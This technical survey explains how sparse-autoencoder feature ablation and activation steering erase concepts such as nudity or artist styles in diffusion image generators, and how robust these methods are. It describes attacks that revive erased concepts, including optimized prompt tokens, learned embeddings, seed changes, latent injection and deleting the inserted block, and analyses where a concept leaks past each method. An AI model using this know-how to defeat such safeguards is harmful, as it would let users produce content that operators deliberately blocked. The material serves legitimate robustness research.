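# How well feature ablation and activation steering keep concepts erased in image generators under adversarial attack

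## Erasing a concept by editing activations, and what an attacker can reach

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion generate pictures from written descriptions. Because they were trained on billions of captioned images from the web, they can produce images their operators don't want, such as nudity or imitations of a living artist's style. Concept erasure methods aim to stop a trained model from producing one chosen concept while it still produces everything else. Most change the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. A newer group leaves the weights alone and edits the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each picture. How well either kind of erasure withstands attack depends partly on the method and partly on which parts of the system the attacker can access.

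### From prompt to picture

When a user types "a horse on a beach", the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector, in a table. A separate neural network, the text encoder, then adjusts these vectors so that each carries some of its context. The encoder's output stays the same throughout image generation.

The image begins as noise, a grid of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A user can fix this grid by fixing the random seed. In Stable Diffusion the grid is a latent, a compressed representation of an image, which a decoder converts to pixels at the end. A large network called the denoiser takes the noisy latent and the encoded prompt and estimates how much of the latent is noise. The software subtracts a little of that estimate and runs the denoiser again, typically for 50 or 100 steps. *Safe Latent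 Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that the process is repeated because removing all the noise at once is too hard.

Every step in fact needs two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making a picture follow its prompt, combines them as

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)),

where z is the noisy latent, c the encoded prompt, ε the denoiser's noise estimate and s a guidance scale, usually somewhere below 20. The larger s is, the harder the prompt pulls. An erasure method that acts inside the denoiser therefore has two passes to deal with at each step.

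In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid and then enlarges it again. At several depths, a cross-attention layer lets each grid position draw information from the most relevant tokens, so positions where the horse is forming draw on "horse". Self-attention layers let positions exchange information with one another but receive no text directly. After each block of these layers, every position holds a vector of activations, which many activation-level methods edit. Others edit the text encoder's activations before denoising starts. FLUX and similar newer generators replace the U-Net with a transformer in which text tokens and image patches pass through shared attention layers, so a method built around separate cross-attention blocks cannot be applied to them unchanged.

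### Changing the weights or changing the activations

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) divides weight-editing erasure into two main forms, training-based and closed-form. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a training-based method, fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from a concept when a prompt names it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form method, computes new cross-attention weights in one algebraic step. *ActErase* (2026) also lists retraining from scratch on filtered data, but notes that this is expensive. Filtering also fails to remove a concept completely. On one set of risky prompts, a nudity detector flagged 743 body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 in pictures from version 2.1, a successor trained on filtered data.

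The usual criticism of weight editing is that it breaks the link between a word and an image but leaves the model able to generate the image. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, point out that the edited part is often small. The cross-attention weights that handle text make up 2.23% of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL. *TINA+* (2026) makes the same criticism. Both papers have a rival method or an attack to promote, but the criticism also bears on activation-level erasure, which removes nothing from the weights.

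Activation-level erasure inserts a small computation at a chosen layer. It reads each activation vector, alters it and passes it on. The difficulty lies in finding the part of the vector that stands for the concept, because a single number in an activation usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to pull them apart. It is a small network, trained on a large collection of activations, that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few learned directions and a leftover:

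x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e.

Each direction d is a feature, each z measures how strongly that feature is active (most z are zero), b is a constant offset, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation the autoencoder does not capture.

In an invented example with three-number activations and no offset, let x = (4.2, 2.9, 4.1) at a position where the horse's mane is forming. Suppose the autoencoder has a "mane" feature with direction (1, 0, 0), active at strength 4, and a "sand" feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), active at strength 5. Together they give (4, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (4, 3, 4), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.1, 0.1). Feature ablation can set the mane feature's strength to zero, which yields (0.2, 2.9, 4.1), or multiply it by a negative number such as −1, which yields (−3.8, 2.9, 4.1). Both edits leave the sand feature unchanged, and both leave in place the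 0.2 along the mane direction that the mane feature did not capture.

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) erases concepts by ablating such features inside the denoiser. Its autoencoders have 20,480 features each, with about 32 active at a time, and they leave 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the error is not negligible in practice. Cywiński and Deja state that they add the error back after the edit, which keeps any trace of the concept it contains. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the same method as replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction, which would give (−4, 3, 4) in the example. This version discards the error, including detail unrelated to the concept.

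A steering vector is a simpler tool: a single direction that a method adds to an activation or subtracts from it. The direction is often the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Subtracting 4 × (1, 0, 0) from x gives (0.2, 2.9, 4.1), the same result as zeroing the feature. At a position that shows only sky, the mane feature has strength zero, so ablation does nothing, but plain steering still subtracts 4 × (1, 0, 0) and gives the vector a value it would never normally have. Some methods therefore use a detector to decide when to subtract, as Cassano and colleagues do in the steering baselines they test.

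### What an attacker can reach

With the narrowest access, a user can only type prompts, see the images and perhaps choose a seed. Even an unskilled user can sometimes bring back an erased concept this way. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) took prompts that had produced nothing forbidden under a benchmark's fixed seed and changed only the starting noise. The erased concept came back in up to 55% of generations, depending on the erasure method. A user can also paste in attack prompts that someone else prepared against another model.

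An attacker who can compute gradients through the model can search for a prompt that revives the concept instead of guessing one. A gradient measures how each small change to the input would change a chosen score, and an optimizer uses it to improve the prompt step by step. UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), assumes access to the erased model's parameters and places three to five optimized tokens in front of an ordinary prompt. Such an attack is adaptive against activation-level erasure only if the intervention is running while the attacker computes the gradients. The finished prompt is plain text, so the attacker can also try it on a hosted copy of the model.

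An attacker who controls the embeddings can bypass the token table and supply a vector directly. The vector need not match any existing word, so the search space is larger than that of prompts. Personalization tools routinely learn such vectors, creating a new token embedding from a user's own photographs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who learns the embedding on the erased model itself, from one who learns it on an ordinary model with the same architecture and then transfers it.

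They make the same distinction for control of the starting noise. Image-editing software often runs the denoising process backwards from an existing picture to find a latent that would lead to it, then runs it forwards again with changes. A latent found this way carries information about the picture, including any erased concept it shows. *TINA+* leaves the prompt empty, so an intervention that edits only the text encoder has very little to change, while one inside the denoiser still acts at every step.

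An attacker who controls activations can write into the network while it runs. The latent-space audit that Deng and colleagues use is similar, but it changes the denoiser's input partway through generation rather than an inner activation. It injects a latent that already contains traces of the concept at an intermediate step and measures whether the model completes the picture. Cywiński and Deja edited activations directly, though to check their features rather than to attack the model. They added the features for a painting style to the activations under an empty prompt, and the model produced pictures in that style. Hardly any ordinary user has this access, so tests that assume it mainly show whether the model can still draw the concept and are less useful for estimating how likely a customer is to get it.

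Anyone who has the weights can undo activation-level erasure by deleting the inserted computation and running the original model, which is still intact. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that their method is practical only where users have no direct access to the model, since removing the block from an openly released one would be relatively easy. Weight-edited models have no inserted block to remove, but they are only partly protected, because fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts in earlier work that Weng and colleagues cite.

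An attacker who has the model's parameters would switch off an activation-level intervention rather than optimize a prompt against it. White-box attack results still matter because they estimate how effectively a prompt could bypass the erasure on a hosted service, if an attacker found one through transfer from a similar model or long trial and error.

### How the tests keep score

Most of the numbers come from two benchmarks. UnlearnCanvas covers styles and objects. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built it from stock photographs of 20 kinds of object, each restyled in 60 artistic styles. The standard evaluation uses 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, with prompts of the form "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". The benchmark includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on these images and classifiers that identify the style and the object in a generated image.

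Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted for the erased concept that the classifier does not recognize as that concept. Before any erasure, the style classifier recognized 98.8% of the model's images, so the baseline UA on styles is about 1%. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images prompted for other concepts of the same kind that the classifier recognizes correctly. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for concepts of the other kind. When the target is a style, IRA covers the remaining styles and CRA covers the objects.

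The retain scores matter because a high UA alone is easy to achieve. ESD and UCE both reach a UA above 98% on styles, but ESD has an IRA of 81% and a CRA of 94%, compared with 60% and 48% for UCE. UA also doesn't measure what appears in place of the erased concept. After ESD erased an object, the classifier mostly labelled the results "Sea" or "Trees" because they showed wavy texture and no clear object.

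The usual source of test prompts for nudity and other unsafe content is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many papers run only the nudity test, using an automatic detector called NudeNet to check the images. I2P is a fixed set, and much of it is of little use for adversarial testing. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34% of the prompts, and kept only about 1,100 as good candidates for adversarial testing. A low count of nude images on I2P therefore shows that a method copes with risky requests from ordinary users, but not that it resists an attacker.

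Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts whose image a detector judges to contain the erased concept. Papers report it before and after an attack, but they use the label "post-ASR" for different quantities. Zhang, Jia and colleagues define "pre-ASR" as the share of prompts that succeed without an attack and "post-ASR" as the additional share that succeed only with one, and they add the two to get the total. Cywiński and Deja use "Post-ASR" for the total. For ESD on nudity, they list 20.42% before the attack and 76.05% after it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report the same 76.05% as the total ASR, so the attack itself added 55.63 percentage points.

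CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a piece of text. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts both into vectors, and the score is the similarity between them, multiplied by 100 in some papers. Whether a high or low score is better depends on the text. A high score against the captions of harmless pictures means the image generator still follows its prompts, while a low score against the name of the erased concept means the concept is hard to find in the image. Cywiński and Deja use both comparisons.

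## Ablating sparse autoencoder features inside the denoising network

Most feature-ablation methods for image generators build on SAeUron. Three later variants, SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch embedding replacement, reuse its procedure for finding a concept's features, but change either how the autoencoder learns those features or what happens at positions where a feature is active.

### Training the autoencoder

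SAeUron uses one autoencoder for objects and another for styles, each trained on the output of a single cross-attention block in the U-Net. To choose the two blocks, Cywiński and Deja disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time, letting each block's input pass straight through, and looked for the block whose removal did the most damage. This was up.1.1 for objects and the next block, up.1.2, for styles.

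The grid at these blocks has 16 × 16 positions, each holding a vector of 1,280 numbers. Each vector is a separate training example, so a picture generated in 50 steps supplies 50 × 256 = 12,800 examples. The autoencoder receives no information about a vector's position in the picture or the step it came from, whereas earlier work on diffusion models had trained a different autoencoder for each step. The training pictures came from 80 one-sentence prompts for each of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas. Cywiński and Deja ran each prompt again for each of the benchmark's 50 styles, adding the style's name at the end.

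The autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the 1,280 numbers of x into 20,480 feature strengths, and TopK keeps the largest k = 32 of them and sets the others to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the feature directions, so x̂ is the activation x without its reconstruction error. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + L_aux / 32,

where L_aux is a reconstruction error computed only with features that have stayed inactive for 10 million examples. It gives those features something to learn, so that they don't stay dead. During training the limit of 32 is an average over a batch of 4,096 vectors, so a detailed patch can use more features than a plain background. During generation the limit is fixed.

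This loss doesn't refer to any concept. The autoencoder learns whatever features reconstruct the activations well, and those features are linked to concepts such as dogs or Cubism only after training. The training data still strongly affects how well the method erases a concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only 25 of the 50 styles, the method erased those 25 with a UA of 99.8%, but the other 25 with a UA of only 51%. To erase nudity, they trained another autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They added one prompt for a naked man and one for a naked woman so that the autoencoder could learn features for nudity.

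The autoencoder was trained only on activations from the denoiser's pass with the prompt, but in use it also processes the pass without the prompt.

### Choosing a concept's features

To link features to a concept c, Cywiński and Deja collect activations from pictures that show it (the set D_c) and from pictures that don't (D_¬c). They then score every feature i at every denoising step t:

score(i, t, c) = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, D_¬c).

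Here μ(i, t, D) is the average strength of feature i at step t over the set D, and a tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. For example, if an "ear" feature makes up 1.5% of the activity in dog pictures and 0.1% elsewhere, its score is 0.014. A "fur" feature with 3% in dog pictures and 2.8% elsewhere scores only 0.002, although it is stronger than the "ear" feature in dog pictures.

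SAeUron then selects the τ_c features with the highest scores. Cywiński and Deja define τ_c as a number of features in the final version of their paper, published at ICML in 2025, but their first preprint described it as a percentile cutoff on the scores. Because the scores depend on the denoising step, the selected features can change as the image forms.

One feature is enough to erase any style. For objects, the number of features has to be tuned individually, and it ranges from one for cats to 30 for trees and waterfalls. In heatmaps, the features selected for dogs often light up on recognizable parts such as ears or paws, but some of these features are not specific to dogs. For the first 10 steps, Cywiński and Deja found the same feature among those selected for dogs and for cats. It responds to the heads of both animals, and erasing one animal visibly damages pictures of the other.

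### The gate and the negative multiplier

During generation, the encoder splits the activation at each position into features, and SAeUron changes the strength fᵢ of feature i by this rule:

fᵢ → γ_c · μ(i, t, D_c) · fᵢ  if feature i is selected and fᵢ > μ(i, t, D),

fᵢ → fᵢ  otherwise.

D is the whole validation set, including examples with and without the concept, and γ_c is a negative multiplier, set to −1 for every style and between −5 and −30 for objects.

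If a selected dog feature has a multiplier of −20 and an average strength of 0.8 in dog pictures, then at a position where its strength is 2.0, the edit changes that strength to −20 × 0.8 × 2.0 = −32. This moves the activation by 34 units along the feature's direction, while setting the feature to zero would move it by only 2. Cywiński and Deja describe the multiplier as "normalized" by the concept average, but the formula multiplies by that average, so the edit is larger for features that are usually strong.

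Cywiński and Deja ablate a feature only when fᵢ > μ(i, t, D), a condition they added to prevent random ablation when a concept's scores are all low. The object validation set has 80 prompts for each of 20 objects, so dog pictures make up a twentieth of it. If the dog feature averages 0.8 on dog pictures and is zero on all the others, its overall average is 0.8 / 20 = 0.04. A strength of 0.05 is above this threshold, so the feature is set to −0.8, while a strength of 0.039 is left unchanged.

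### Does the reconstruction error get through?

Cywiński and Deja's pseudocode doesn't confirm the statement in their text that they add the error back. The relevant line computes

W_dec ẑ + b + (z − ẑ),

where z holds the feature strengths before the edit and ẑ those after it. The last bracket is a list of 20,480 numbers, and the rest of the line is a vector of 1,280, so the sum is impossible as written. Decoding the bracket first would make the sizes match but would cancel the edit, since W_dec ẑ + W_dec(z − ẑ) = W_dec z. To match the text, the bracket should be x − x̂, the reconstruction error. The line then simplifies to

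x + W_dec(ẑ − z).

In this form, SAeUron keeps the original activation and shifts it only along the selected directions. Where no gate opens, the activation stays the same. The formula that Cassano and colleagues give uses only the decoder output, W_dec ẑ + b, so it alters even images without the concept.

The text is probably more reliable than the pseudocode, because the pseudocode line looks like a mistake in writing down the correction. The Eval-Learn toolkit's reimplementation of Cywiński and Deja's method adds a "residual correction" after decoding but edits only the pass with the prompt, which can make the edit much stronger. Suppose the edit shifts the noise estimate by the same amount δ in each pass it is applied to. Under the guidance formula, editing both passes shifts the combined estimate by δ, while editing only the prompted pass shifts it by s · δ, or 7.5 δ at the toolkit's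 default guidance scale.

The toolkit also selects features differently for any concept other than nudity. It generates 20 pictures of the concept and takes the features with the highest average strength at step 10, without comparing them with other pictures. Under this rule, the "fur" feature from the earlier example would rank above the "ear" feature. A robustness score for "SAeUron" from such a toolkit may therefore measure a rather different intervention from the published one.

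### SAEmnesia: one feature per concept

SAeUron's scores are low even for its best features. For flowers, the highest is 0.0166, so no feature's share of the activity rises by more than 1.7 percentage points when flowers are present. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores to feature splitting, an autoencoder's tendency to spread one concept over many features. They start from an ordinary trained autoencoder, assign each labeled concept to its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with extra loss terms.

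The main extra term is −log σ(v), where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term applies only when the concept is present. It falls from 0.69 at v = 0 to 0.05 at v = 3, so training pushes the dog feature up whenever the label is "dog". A second term penalizes correlation between object features and style features, and a third penalizes large feature values in general. The labels come from the prompts, so every position in a dog picture counts as "dog", including the grass.

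The flower feature's score rises to 0.0404 after this training. SAEmnesia then erases flowers by applying SAeUron's gate and multiplier to that one feature. It also has fewer settings to tune. SAeUron has up to 210 combinations to try per object, from up to 30 feature counts and seven multipliers, while SAEmnesia has only the seven multipliers.

| Object | Features ablated by SAeUron | SAeUron's multiplier | SAEmnesia's multiplier (one feature) |
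|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | −15 | −10 |
| Dogs | 2 | −20 | −5 |
| Frogs | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Horses | 25 | −25 | −15 |
| Humans | 25 | −20 | −5 |
| Jellyfish | 25 | −15 | −1 |
| Waterfalls | 30 | −30 | −20 |

Across all 20 objects, the average multiplier shrinks from about −21 to −6.6. The size of the edit also depends on how strong the feature is, so the smaller multiplier doesn't by itself make the edit three times smaller. If training doubles a feature's usual strength, both μ and f double, and the same multiplier produces an edit four times as large.

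On object erasure, Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia averages 91.5% over UA and the two retain scores, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron, which they reran using its released code and autoencoders. Cywiński and Deja's original SAeUron results average 90.0%, with a lower UA than the rerun (78.8% against 87.2%) but much better retention. SAEmnesia leads those original results by 1.5 points, compared with 9.2 for the rerun.

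The supervision is also weaker than "one concept, one feature" suggests. It trains the assigned feature to be active when the concept is present, but no term specifically stops other features from carrying the concept too, and the penalty on large values discourages this only indirectly. Cassano and colleagues show that a simple classifier can recognize objects almost as well from the top feature as from all of them. The top feature is therefore a good detector, but the others may still carry the concept. Similar objects also still interfere with each other, because the correlation penalty doesn't apply between two objects. In the main version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs share their most active feature at 10 steps, the same number as in SAeUron.

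### SAEParate: separating whole patterns

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, accept that a concept may use many features and try to make each concept's pattern of features distinct. Their method, SAEParate, targets cases such as erasing dogs in Cartoon style while keeping dogs in other styles and flowers in Cartoon style. When SAeUron erases Cartoon-style dogs, it also degrades Cartoon-style flowers.

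For each training picture, SAEParate averages the feature values over all positions, before TopK. It gives more weight to positions where the denoiser's cross-attention links the picture to the words for the concept, so a dog counts for more than the lawn behind it. The average, scaled to length 1, is a vector u. SAEParate then adds a contrastive loss to the usual reconstruction loss. For a picture i and another picture j of the same concept, the loss is

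−log [exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ)],

averaged over all such pairs. The sum runs over every other picture in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences (it has nothing to do with SAeUron's τ_c). The loss is small when pictures of the same concept have similar patterns and pictures of different concepts don't. Activations from neighboring denoising steps of the same concept serve as ready-made matching pairs. Kim and colleagues also give the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, because a single matrix multiplication may not be flexible enough to separate the patterns. Erasure itself works as in SAeUron, with top-scoring features and a negative multiplier.

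Well-separated patterns can still share a feature. If dogs have the pattern (3, 1, 0) and cats have (0, 1, 3), the similarity between them is only 0.1, yet both use the middle feature. The contrastive loss makes the highest-scoring features more likely to belong to one concept, which mainly helps retention. It does not require the selected features to contain everything the denoiser needs to draw a dog.

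### Patch embedding replacement: detecting without steering

Large negative multipliers often push activations far outside their normal range, and the pictures can show gray blobs or ghostly shapes. Cassano and colleagues therefore propose patch embedding replacement (PER), which uses the features only to find the concept. PER has no multiplier to tune and works with the existing autoencoders of SAeUron, SAEmnesia and other methods.

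At each step, PER marks every position where at least one selected feature is above its overall average, the same condition as SAeUron's gate. It then replaces the whole activation vector at each marked position with the vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture. For example, if PER is erasing dogs and the picture shows a dog on a beach, the dog's positions receive activations from the sand, sea or sky. PER can also mark the positions around each detection, and Cassano and colleagues use a margin of one position by default. If the concept covers the entire grid, there is nothing to copy, so PER fills the grid with random noise.

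At marked positions, the replacement removes the whole original vector, including the reconstruction error. An ear that the autoencoder only partly captures therefore disappears completely, provided that some selected feature detects it. At unmarked positions, the original vector passes through unchanged. PER thus depends entirely on detection, whereas SAeUron also depends on the strength of its intervention.

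### Where a concept could get through

In these designs, information about a concept could get past the edit in several ways. Only an attack can show whether the denoiser can generate the concept from that information.

The gate lets a selected feature pass if its strength is at or below its average. For the dog feature in the worked example, that average is 0.04, a twentieth of its usual strength in dog pictures, so a single feature can carry very little through at any one position. Features that are also common in other pictures have higher averages, so they can carry more. TopK can also keep a feature from being ablated. If an ear feature has the 33rd-highest strength at some position, the encoder sets it to zero, so SAeUron has nothing to ablate there and the ear's contribution ends up in the reconstruction error.

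If an implementation adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, that error reaches the next block unchanged, whichever features and multiplier the operator chooses. SAEmnesia and SAEParate reorganize the features but have no loss term that keeps a concept out of the error.

The unselected features leave a larger opening for attack, at least by number, since SAeUron ablates only 30 of 20,480 features even for waterfalls. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to name the object in a picture from 40 features, two per object. The selected features did best, but 40 random ones also beat guessing by a wide margin, so features below the top of the ranking also carry information about the objects. Because the ranking comes from plainly worded prompts, a feature that matters only for an unusual depiction of a dog would score low and not be selected. Some concepts may have no small set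 of features to ablate. Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron reduced the share of inappropriate images across the broader I2P categories only from 46.9% to 44.6%, and they suggest that its features capture visible parts such as ears and whiskers better than abstract notions like hate or harassment.

Blocks other than the edited one can also contribute to the concept. When Cywiński and Deja disabled the object block completely, objects looked worse but remained visible. Disabling the style block removed the style almost entirely, which fits SAeUron's higher UA on styles (95.8%) than on objects (78.8%). Later cross-attention blocks receive the prompt again, and a U-Net has shortcut connections that carry activations past the edited block. Denoising steps left unedited can contribute to the concept too. SAEmnesia allows the operator to leave the first steps unedited, and Cassano and colleagues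 did so for their example pictures to reduce artifacts, but not for their main benchmark scores.

Finally, a concept can survive in neighboring patches where none of its selected features is active. Cassano and colleagues tested this with SAeUron's features and found that UA was 49% when PER replaced only the marked positions, and 85% when it also replaced the margin of one position. With SAEmnesia's features, copying from the nearest unmarked position erased less than copying from a random one (60% against 78%), as expected if the nearest positions still carry traces of the object.

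SAeUron's own edit has no margin and acts on the same positions as PER without a margin, yet it reached a UA of 87% in these tests. Its large negative multipliers must therefore do more than remove the concept where the features detect it. Presumably they also damage the surrounding picture, which may account for some of the measured erasure.

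## Steering and redirecting activations in the text encoder and attention layers

SAeUron and its variants edit the picture as it forms, using an autoencoder trained on the denoiser's activations. Other methods edit the prompt in the text encoder before denoising starts, or change the denoiser's activations without an autoencoder. What they do to an activation falls into four types:

- A constant shift adds the same vector every time.
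- A projection removes however much of the concept's direction the activation contains.
- A conditional edit checks for the concept first and does nothing if it finds none.
- A replacement overwrites part of the activation with values from harmless pictures.

In an invented example, let each activation have two numbers, the first for the amount of the concept and the second for everything else.

| Edit | Ordinary mention (4, 3) | Strong mention (7, 3) | Unrelated prompt (−1, 3) |
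|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift: subtract 4 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (−5, 3) |
| Projection: remove the first number | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Conditional edit: remove it only if positive | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Replacement: set it to a harmless average of 0.5 | (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 3) |

Erasure is easier in this example than in a real network, because the concept occupies exactly one number and its position is known. In a real network, each method has to estimate where the concept is, and a wrong estimate leaves some of the concept in place.

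### Concept Steerers: a constant shift

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, train a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's activations and use it to build a steering vector:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C)).

Here x holds the activations of the user's prompt at one layer of the text encoder, with a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The operator writes a second prompt that describes the concept, and x_C holds that prompt's activations at the same layer. For nudity, the second prompt is a list of nine words and phrases such as "naked" and "topless". ENC is the autoencoder's encoder, which turns each vector of x_C into 3,072 feature strengths, and W_dec is the autoencoder's decoder matrix. λ sets the strength of the shift. A negative λ pushes the user's prompt away from the concept, and a positive one pushes it closer.

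The user's prompt never passes through the autoencoder, so it loses no detail to reconstruction error. The shift depends only on the concept prompt and λ, so the operator can compute it once and add it to every prompt. The shift is also less sparse than the method's name suggests, because Kim and Ghadiyaram train the autoencoder to keep 32 features per token but drop this limit when they steer. The limit cut off information needed for both erasure and image quality.

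They also argue that the autoencoder's nonlinearity is essential, since simply adding λx_C left some nudity in their example images or spoiled them. The algebra gives a plainer explanation. If b is the autoencoder's constant offset and e_C its reconstruction error on the concept prompt, then

W_dec ENC(x_C) = x_C − b − e_C.

The method therefore removes the offset and the error from the concept prompt's own activations, then subtracts what remains. Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried removing only the offset or only the error, and both variants did worse than the full method in the example images. The offset probably captures much of what all prompts have in common. If so, the subtracted vector resembles an ordinary steering vector computed as a difference of averages.

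For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they steer at layer 10 of the text encoder's 12. On I2P, this left nudity in 0.36% of images, compared with 3.85% for the worst of the five layers they tested. They suggest that later layers represent abstract concepts better. Nudity fell gradually as λ became more negative, from 17.8% of images in the undefended model to 2.59% at λ = −0.1, 0.87% at −0.3 and 0.36% at −0.5. These figures may slightly overstate the method's effectiveness, because the autoencoder was trained on the I2P prompts themselves, though without labels.

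Kim and Ghadiyaram use a steering strength of −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for sets of attack prompts. A deployed service would have to choose one value without knowing which prompts were attacks. Steering seems to affect the quality of harmless pictures only slightly. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are statistically more alike, rose from 16.7 to 18.7 on COCO captions. In a study with 22 participants, people favored the steered pictures in 44.7% of choices and the originals in 44.9%.

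A constant shift assumes that every prompt for the concept expresses it in the same direction and in roughly the same amount. The method also adds the shift token by token, so the fifth token of the user's prompt receives the shift computed from the fifth token of the concept prompt, whatever the two tokens are. It fails to erase the concept when a prompt expresses it in a different direction or more strongly than the shift can offset. Because the shift is constant, an optimized input might also cancel it.

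### CASteer: removing a direction

In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) match the size of the edit to the amount of the concept present. They edit the outputs of the denoiser's cross-attention layers and need no autoencoder. To find the direction for Snoopy, they generate pictures from 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). At each layer and denoising step, they average the outputs over all positions and subtract the average without Snoopy from the average with him. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. For nudity, they use 210 pairs of prompts about people.

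During generation, CASteer changes the output c at each position to

c − β⟨s, c⟩s,

where the dot product ⟨s, c⟩ measures how far c extends in the direction s. With β = 1, this is a projection that removes the direction completely. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which reflects the activation to the opposite side and keeps its length the same, so (4, 3) in the example becomes (−4, 3).

Reflection can add some of the concept to an unrelated activation, for example by turning (−1, 3) into (1, 3). To avoid this, a clipped version acts only where the dot product is positive, which makes it a conditional edit. At high strengths on SANA, a newer transformer-based generator, the unclipped version left 9 detections of exposed body parts on I2P at β = 2 and 21 at β = 4, while the clipped version left 2 at both settings. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that the unclipped version did worse because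 positions with negative dot products had turned positive.

Another experiment compared CASteer with a constant shift at the same layers. A shift of 2 lowered the CLIPScore for Snoopy, the concept to be erased, only from 78.5 to 72.7, while unclipped CASteer lowered it to 45.8. The constant shift also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse more, though they should have stayed the same (an FID of 141 from the originals, compared with 93 for CASteer). Restricting the constant shift to positions with a positive dot product barely changed the Snoopy score (72.8), so most of CASteer's advantage comes from adjusting the size of the edit. The experiment tested only constant shifts of 1 and 2 inside cross-attention, and none in the text encoder.

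The method relies on a single direction per layer and step to represent the concept. Anything at right angles to s passes through unchanged, including any aspect of the concept that the prompt pairs didn't capture. This limitation seems to matter more for broad concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, clipped CASteer cut detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 646 to 7. To erase all seven I2P categories together, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the categories' vectors into one, and the share of inappropriate images fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%.

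A projection applied to activations can sometimes be turned into a weight edit. If s is the same at every step and there is no clipping, the projection is a matrix multiplication, and an operator can multiply it into the layer's last weight matrix before releasing the model. Users then have no inserted computation to delete.

### Interpret-then-Deactivate: editing only after detection

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses one autoencoder both to detect a concept in the prompt and to remove it. The method, Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD), works inside the text encoder, on the output of block 8 (blocks are numbered 0 to 11). The autoencoder has 524,288 features, with 64 active per token. Smaller autoencoders were worse at distinguishing the erased concepts from others.

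ItD selects features more strictly than SAeUron. To erase a concept such as "Bill Clinton", which has two tokens, it records each feature's highest activation on either token and keeps the strongest features. It does the same for a list of concepts to preserve, then discards from the target's set every feature that also appears in any of theirs. To erase 50 celebrities, Tian and colleagues preserved 100 others along with 1,000 COCO captions. ItD can erase several concepts at once by combining their feature sets, with no further training.

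The method multiplies the remaining features by a negative number and decodes the result. In example images, −2 was enough for celebrities and artistic styles, and −4 for nudity. If e is a token's original activation and ê the edited reconstruction, ItD then compares

‖e − ê‖²

with a threshold and passes on either ê or the untouched e. The published formula doesn't state which side of the threshold means that the concept is present. A large distance presumably does, because the classification improves as the multiplier becomes more negative. For example, a multiplier of −2 changes a feature of strength 4 to −8. If the feature's direction has length 1, this moves the activation by 12 and contributes 144 to the squared distance. For a harmless token no selected feature is active, so only the ordinary reconstruction error remains.

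With this check, ItD changes other content very little. After the 50 celebrities were erased, a face classifier recognized none of them, and images of the 100 preserved celebrities did not measurably differ from the original model's. On 10,000 real user prompts not used in training, ItD's FID was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for the next best method. With multipliers below −2, the check classified more than 95% of these prompts as harmless.

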